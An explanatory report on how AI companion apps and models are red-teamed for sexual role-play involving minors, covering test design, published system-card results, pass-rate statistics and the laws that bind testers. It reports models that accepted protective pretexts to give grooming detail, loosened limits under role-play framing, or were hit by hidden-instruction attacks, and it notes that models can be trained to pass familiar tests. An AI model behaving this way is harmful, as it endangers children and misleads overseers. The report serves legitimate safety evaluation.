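Seewa AI told users that their conversations were encrypted and would stay between them and their companions, but its developer could read every chat. He told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that he needed to encrypt everything as soon as possible. His moderation tool had flagged one conversation, out of thousands, as possible child sexual abuse material, and he didn't need open access to all the others to find it.

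If the US government required companies to scan, courts could treat the scans as government searches, which the Fourth Amendment restricts. Voluntary scanning by a company generally avoids this problem.

None of these checks applies to a model that someone runs without filters on their own computer. Extending them there would require the state or a software company to inspect what people write at home, and the evidence that fictional role-play leads to abuse is far too weak to justify that.

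## How red-teaming and outside tests check compliance

Red-teaming means trying to make a system break its rules, and the results depend heavily on the method. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports safe responses to 99.9 percent of single harmful requests about child safety. In longer conversations, without the standing instructions that Anthropic adds on its website, the model behaved appropriately only 84 percent of the time.

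Both figures cover child safety in general. Anthropic doesn't publish a separate score for sexual role-play with childlike characters, so its results can't show how often such role-play gets through.

### Designing a test

There seems to be no published standard test for this kind of role-play, so this design is a proposal. Testers should first write down what counts as a failure, including how the operator treats age play between adults. Otherwise, each grader will apply their own rule.

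Every forbidden test case needs a permitted counterpart that is as similar as possible. Otherwise, a model that refused all romance would get a perfect score.

| Situation | Forbidden case | Permitted counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Stated child | A sexual scene with a character whose card gives an age under 18 | The same character in a family story with nothing sexual in it |
| Implied minor | A sexual scene with a character whose school year puts them under 18 | The same plot with two office workers in their thirties |
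| Childlike adult | A sexual scene with a character who is a child in everything but the stated age | The same plot with a short, shy adult who plainly leads an adult life |

On a service that bans all erotica, the counterparts involving adults have to stop at romance.

Single-message tests take little work and are easy to compare between models. Long conversations take more work, but they can reveal whether a model stops accounting for a character's age or complies after first refusing. Some should reveal the age late, and others should have the user play the younger character. Testers also need to run neutral stories, in which the user doesn't seek forbidden content, to check whether the model introduces it.

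Native speakers should write the test cases in each language, since a translated school year can imply a different age. Two trained graders should judge each conversation separately, without knowing which model produced it, and a third should settle disagreements. The published results should include how often the graders disagreed. An AI model can do a first pass, but people need to check a random sample of the conversations it passed as well as those it failed, to find violations it missed.

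Graders should also record how serious each failure was, when it happened and who introduced the forbidden element, because a model that stops one message late has a different fault from one that writes a whole scene.

Testers should keep some cases secret and replace them regularly, because developers can train a model to pass a familiar test. In discussing attacks on AI agents, Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can create a false sense of security.

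Testing these policies can be distressing, and some testers may be survivors of abuse. Testers should be volunteers, work short sessions, have access to counselling and be free to stop without giving a reason. Software can end a test conversation as soon as the outcome is clear, so people don't have to read the rest. Anthropic has wellness standards for the outside workers it uses in safety testing.

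### What the companies disclose

Anthropic's policy experts describe a simulated user's character, aims and tactics. Another Claude model plays that user, and the tested model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout the conversation. The table shows the child-safety results from the September card. "API" means the model as developers receive it, without a system prompt. Claude.ai is Anthropic's chatbot site.

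| Model | Single harmful requests, API | Long conversations, API | Long conversations, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 99.90% | 84% (±6) | 100% |
| Opus 5 | 100% | 86% (±4) | 99% (±2) |
| Sonnet 5 | 99.95% | 88% (±3) | 96% (±2) |
| Fable 5 | 100% | 88% (±5) | 98% (±2) |
| Mythos 5 | 100% | 89% (±5) | Not available there |

In some of the 16 percent of cases that Fable 5.1 failed, it accepted an academic or protective reason for a question and gave too much detail about grooming tactics. Anthropic argues that these details already appear in protective literature and wouldn't meaningfully help an offender. In a few responses, the model gave some technical help with systems for making or distributing abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. Anthropic doesn't describe any failures in which the model wrote sexual scenes about children.

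Role-play still gives some reason to worry. Anthropic's reviewers found that Opus 5 sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, and this happened across several subjects. They had also noticed that fictional and role-play framings could sway the model.

Anthropic's test categories make compliance harder to check. Its child-safety tests in 2025 covered sexualization, grooming, the promotion of child marriage and other abuse, according to Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*. The company has since merged its grooming and sexualization tests, according to *Section 8*, an online summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview. If a new model did better on one and worse on the other, the combined score might not change.

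The September card doesn't give the number of child-safety conversations either, but the margins of error suggest it is probably around 150. For a pass rate *p* measured on *n* conversations, the usual 95 percent margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A pass rate of 84 percent with a margin of 6 points corresponds to about 140 conversations, and the results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 correspond to 150 to 160. The same formula fits the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 results in Anthropic's election tests, where the company discloses the number of conversations, 120.

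Fable 5.1 refused none of the permitted child-safety requests sent through the API and 0.17 percent of those sent on claude.ai. That is very little over-refusal, but Anthropic doesn't report how many of the requests involved fiction. It tested single messages in seven languages and published only the combined child-safety result.

Because Anthropic bans all erotic chat, its results also can't show how well a model with an adult mode would judge characters' ages.

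The other developers' cards offer less to work with:

- Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, reports that the model met launch thresholds set by expert teams, without stating the thresholds.
- OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, from August 2025, gives a separate score for sexual content involving minors, including on difficult conversations of several turns. It doesn't separate role-play from other requests.
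- xAI's 2026 card for Grok 4.20 combines all harmful requests in one violation rate.

These cards go out of date quickly. Anthropic has already followed Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the newer card. A problem can still persist across several cards. In June, Anthropic acknowledged room for improvement in some areas of child safety and said it was working on this in training, but the September API result for long conversations was no better.

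### What a clean result proves

A model that passes every trial may still fail in use. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 percent gives an upper bound on *p* of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*.

If a model passes all 300 trials, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 0.99 percent. A model that failed 1 percent of the time would pass all 300 slightly less than one time in twenty. Anthropic reported that Claude Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 harmful election requests.

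| Trials, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The bound applies only to the kind of trial the testers ran. If they divide 300 trials equally among stated children, implied minors and childlike adults, the bound for each group is 3 percent. If they also split each group equally across seven languages, each combination gets about 14 trials, and its bound is nearly 20 percent. To support a claim about implied minors in Hindi, testers need to run separate trials for that combination.

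Repeated runs of one scenario aren't independent, because a model that handles it well once will probably do so again. Statisticians estimate how many independent runs the results are worth with the formula *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the total number of runs, *m* is the number of runs per scenario, and *ρ* measures how alike those runs are, from 0 to 1. For example, Anthropic's 120 election conversations came from 12 scenarios, each run ten times, so *n* is 120 and *m* is 10.

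Suppose the child-safety set has the same structure and *ρ* is 0.5. The 150 or so conversations would then give about as much information as 27 independent ones. Fable 5.1's perfect score on claude.ai would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 10 percent, compared with 2 percent if every conversation were independent. This *ρ* is a guess, but a company could calculate the real value from its own data and publish it. For the same money, it will usually learn more from 300 scenarios run once than from 30 run ten times.

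Grading errors also weaken the result. If graders miss half the failures involving implied minors, the true bound for that group is twice the calculated one.

### Ordinary users and determined ones

Most users never ask for a forbidden scene, so violations in their conversations tend to be accidental. A romance may drift into forbidden content, a character's age may come up late, or the model may make an adult character childlike. Test scripts that imitate users with bad intentions won't find many of these violations. An operator can find them by testing with invented stories that resemble ordinary use, or by reviewing a properly protected sample of real conversations.

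Determined users try again after a refusal. If a model wrongly complies with 1 percent of attempts, a person who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from refusals and share what worked. Once they do, the failure rate from the original test is a poor predictor of the next user's chance of success.

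A low average success rate for attacks can hide a few serious weaknesses, as results Anthropic published from another field illustrate. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios to trick Opus 5 into following hidden instructions. With the model's step-by-step reasoning switched on and no extra safeguards, only 0.56 percent of attempts succeeded, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the attacker would have succeeded in about 27 scenarios, so the successes were concentrated in certain ones.

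The results are only indirect evidence about role-play, but they suggest that companies should publish two figures for it: the share of attempts in which the model breaks the policy, and the share of scenarios in which it does so at least once in many attempts.

Account penalties can interrupt this kind of persistence. A company should therefore test its product once with penalties off, to measure the model and filters on their own, and once with penalties on, to measure how far a persistent user gets before losing access.

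### Why a product can fail when its model passes

Anthropic ran the same child-safety conversations with the same model on the API and on claude.ai, where the system prompt raised the score from 84 to 100 percent. Neither test included Anthropic's other production protections, such as real-time monitoring, so both scores may understate how well the deployed service performs.

A companion app built on the model doesn't get claude.ai's system prompt. Anthropic encourages operators to add safeguards to their own prompts, but an operator may use its prompt mainly to tell the model to stay in character and keep the user engaged. The operator may also retrain the model, drop old messages that contain a character's age, or add a picture generator that the model's developer never tested.

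Conversely, a product's filters can catch scenes that its model writes. Operators therefore need to test both the model alone, to see what happens if the filters miss something, and the finished app, to see what users receive. The app test should use the app's real character cards, including the most popular ones, and operators should repeat it whenever they change the model, prompt or filters.

### When the test itself may be a crime

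The most direct way to test an image generator is to ask it for illegal pictures and count how many it makes. In Britain, making such a picture is a crime even for a tester. English law has a defence of legitimate reason for possessing or showing an indecent image of a child, but not for making one.

Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, explained that companies were barred from testing or faced significant legal risk if they did, so they couldn't tell when their safeguards failed. Hanson was the Home Office minister responsible for the bill that became the Crime and Policing Act. The bill already contained a power to authorize tests of image generators for child abuse material. In November 2025 the government widened that power to cover other material, including advice on grooming, extreme pornography and intimate images shared or made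 without consent.

BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that a UK plan would let technology companies and child safety charities test models before release, and that some campaigners wanted the government to go further. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records the argument made for the change in the House of Lords, which was that testers might otherwise be prosecuted for images they created while testing.

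Sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* have been in force since June 29, 2026, but they only let ministers create the defence for testers by regulations. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* describes the intended scheme, in which Parliament would have to approve the regulations and the Home Secretary would then authorize particular testers, set conditions and charge fees. A tester who broke the conditions could face a fine. Ministers don't appear to have made any regulations by early December, so testers can't yet rely on the defence.

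The defence, once it exists, could cover written role-play as well as images. The Act's list of offences does not include the new offence concerning realistic images of adults pretending to be under 16, but ministers can add it. That offence already has its own defence for people with a legitimate reason.

Text may also pose a legal risk for Australian testers, because an offensive written scene about an invented child can be illegal in Australia. The federal defences for research and content filters might cover some projects, but New South Wales has separate offences. Moving the test abroad doesn't fully remove the risk, because an Australian colleague who opens the transcripts online may be accessing illegal material.

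The US law against obscene images of invented children has a defence for someone who possesses fewer than three such images and promptly destroys or reports them. That could help a person who came across one by accident, but it doesn't cover production, and a systematic test might produce hundreds. Testing text output is much less risky because prosecutors have brought few cases over text, though obscenity law has no exemption for testers.

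American proposals for a "safe harbour", meaning legal protection for people who follow set conditions, address different parts of the problem:

- Riana Pfefferkorn, the Stanford researcher, has urged Congress to protect companies that test their models for this material in good faith.
- OpenAI has asked states to protect good-faith prevention work.
- The PROACTIV AI Data Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would limit developers' liability when they screen training data for abuse images. It deals with data rather than with what a finished model produces.
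- Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI companies promise not to sue or ban good-faith researchers. This would help outsiders whose tests break a company's terms, but a company can't waive the criminal law.

The United States still appears to have no general federal protection for testers who generate illegal images. Congress could follow the British model, with named testers, secure systems and a duty to destroy the output. An exemption for anyone who claims to be doing research would be too easy to abuse.

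### Testing without making the material

Testers can assess an image model's capability without producing illegal images by checking separately whether it can depict children in ordinary settings and whether it can depict adult nudity. If it can do both, the developer should assume that it could combine them. This test doesn't measure how well the safeguards would stop a user.

The operator can test its request filter without producing any pictures by disconnecting the image generator and recording which requests the filter lets through. This method can't detect a model that makes an illegal picture in response to an innocent request, so the operator also needs to check outputs.

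Testers have more options with text. They can give a model innocent stories and ask how old the characters are, which measures its judgement of age directly. They can also cap the length of a reply, because the opening words often show whether the model has agreed or refused. An operator could run thousands of these trials at low cost, in any language, with little distress to its graders. But the trials don't test whether the model still acts on its judgement an hour into a story that the user is enjoying, which is the hardest part of role-play.

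*Safety by Design for Generative AI*, published in 2024 by Thorn and the nonprofit All Tech Is Human, asks developers to stress-test throughout development, within the law, whether their models can produce abuse material, and to use the findings in training. It also advises them to keep depictions of children out of training sets that contain adult sexual content, which makes it harder for a model to learn to combine the two. The first companies to commit to these principles included Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but not xAI.

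The 2024 *Generative AI Profile* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives more general advice. It lists obscene and abusive content, including synthetic CSAM, among the risks that organizations should manage. It warns that pre-release tests may not match real-world use, and that the quality of red-teaming depends on the team's expertise and background. A second NIST report from that year, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content*, discusses technical ways to keep generators from producing CSAM.

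Thorn and NIST both give sensible advice on process, but neither sets a pass mark or a minimum number of trials for role-play. A company could follow all of their advice without publishing anything an outsider could check.

### Tests by outsiders and regulators

Company testers can run thousands of trials and switch off individual safeguards to see what each one contributes. But they choose the cases, the grading standard and which results to publish. Anthropic names several outside organizations that tested Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, but names none in its section on child safety.

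Outside groups usually test the product that people use, and they have no reason to hide its failures. But they tend to run few trials and to report striking conversations without saying how many attempts they made, as in the campaigners' test of Ani. Common Sense Media's work is more systematic, but it mostly concerns teenage users.

The same is true of the KORA benchmark. Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* reports that the average model failed nearly half of the scenarios, across 25 categories of risk. That result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 99.9 percent, because a model could treat child users badly while refusing every sexual scene with a child character.

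Regulators can require companies to disclose information they wouldn't volunteer. eSafety did this to learn which models the four companion services ran and which ones lacked filters, but it didn't test the companies' answers. In Britain, the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet describes separate defences for Ofcom and the intelligence agencies to the new image-generator offence. Ofcom's defence also covers people who assist its online safety work, but the offence and its defences are not yet in force. Authorization under the testing scheme might also let the Internet Watch Foundation examine chatbots like those it found in 2025, when its remit prevented it from checking what they could generate.

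A regulator could commission an independent test that runs the same cases on several companion apps. The operators would supply accounts but wouldn't see the cases in advance. The testers would publish the number of trials and failures for stated children, implied minors and childlike adults, and the number of permitted scenes each app refused. They would give each app's transcripts only to its operator. If an app failed in 1 percent of cases in a group, a first round with 300 separate scenarios in that group would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one failure.
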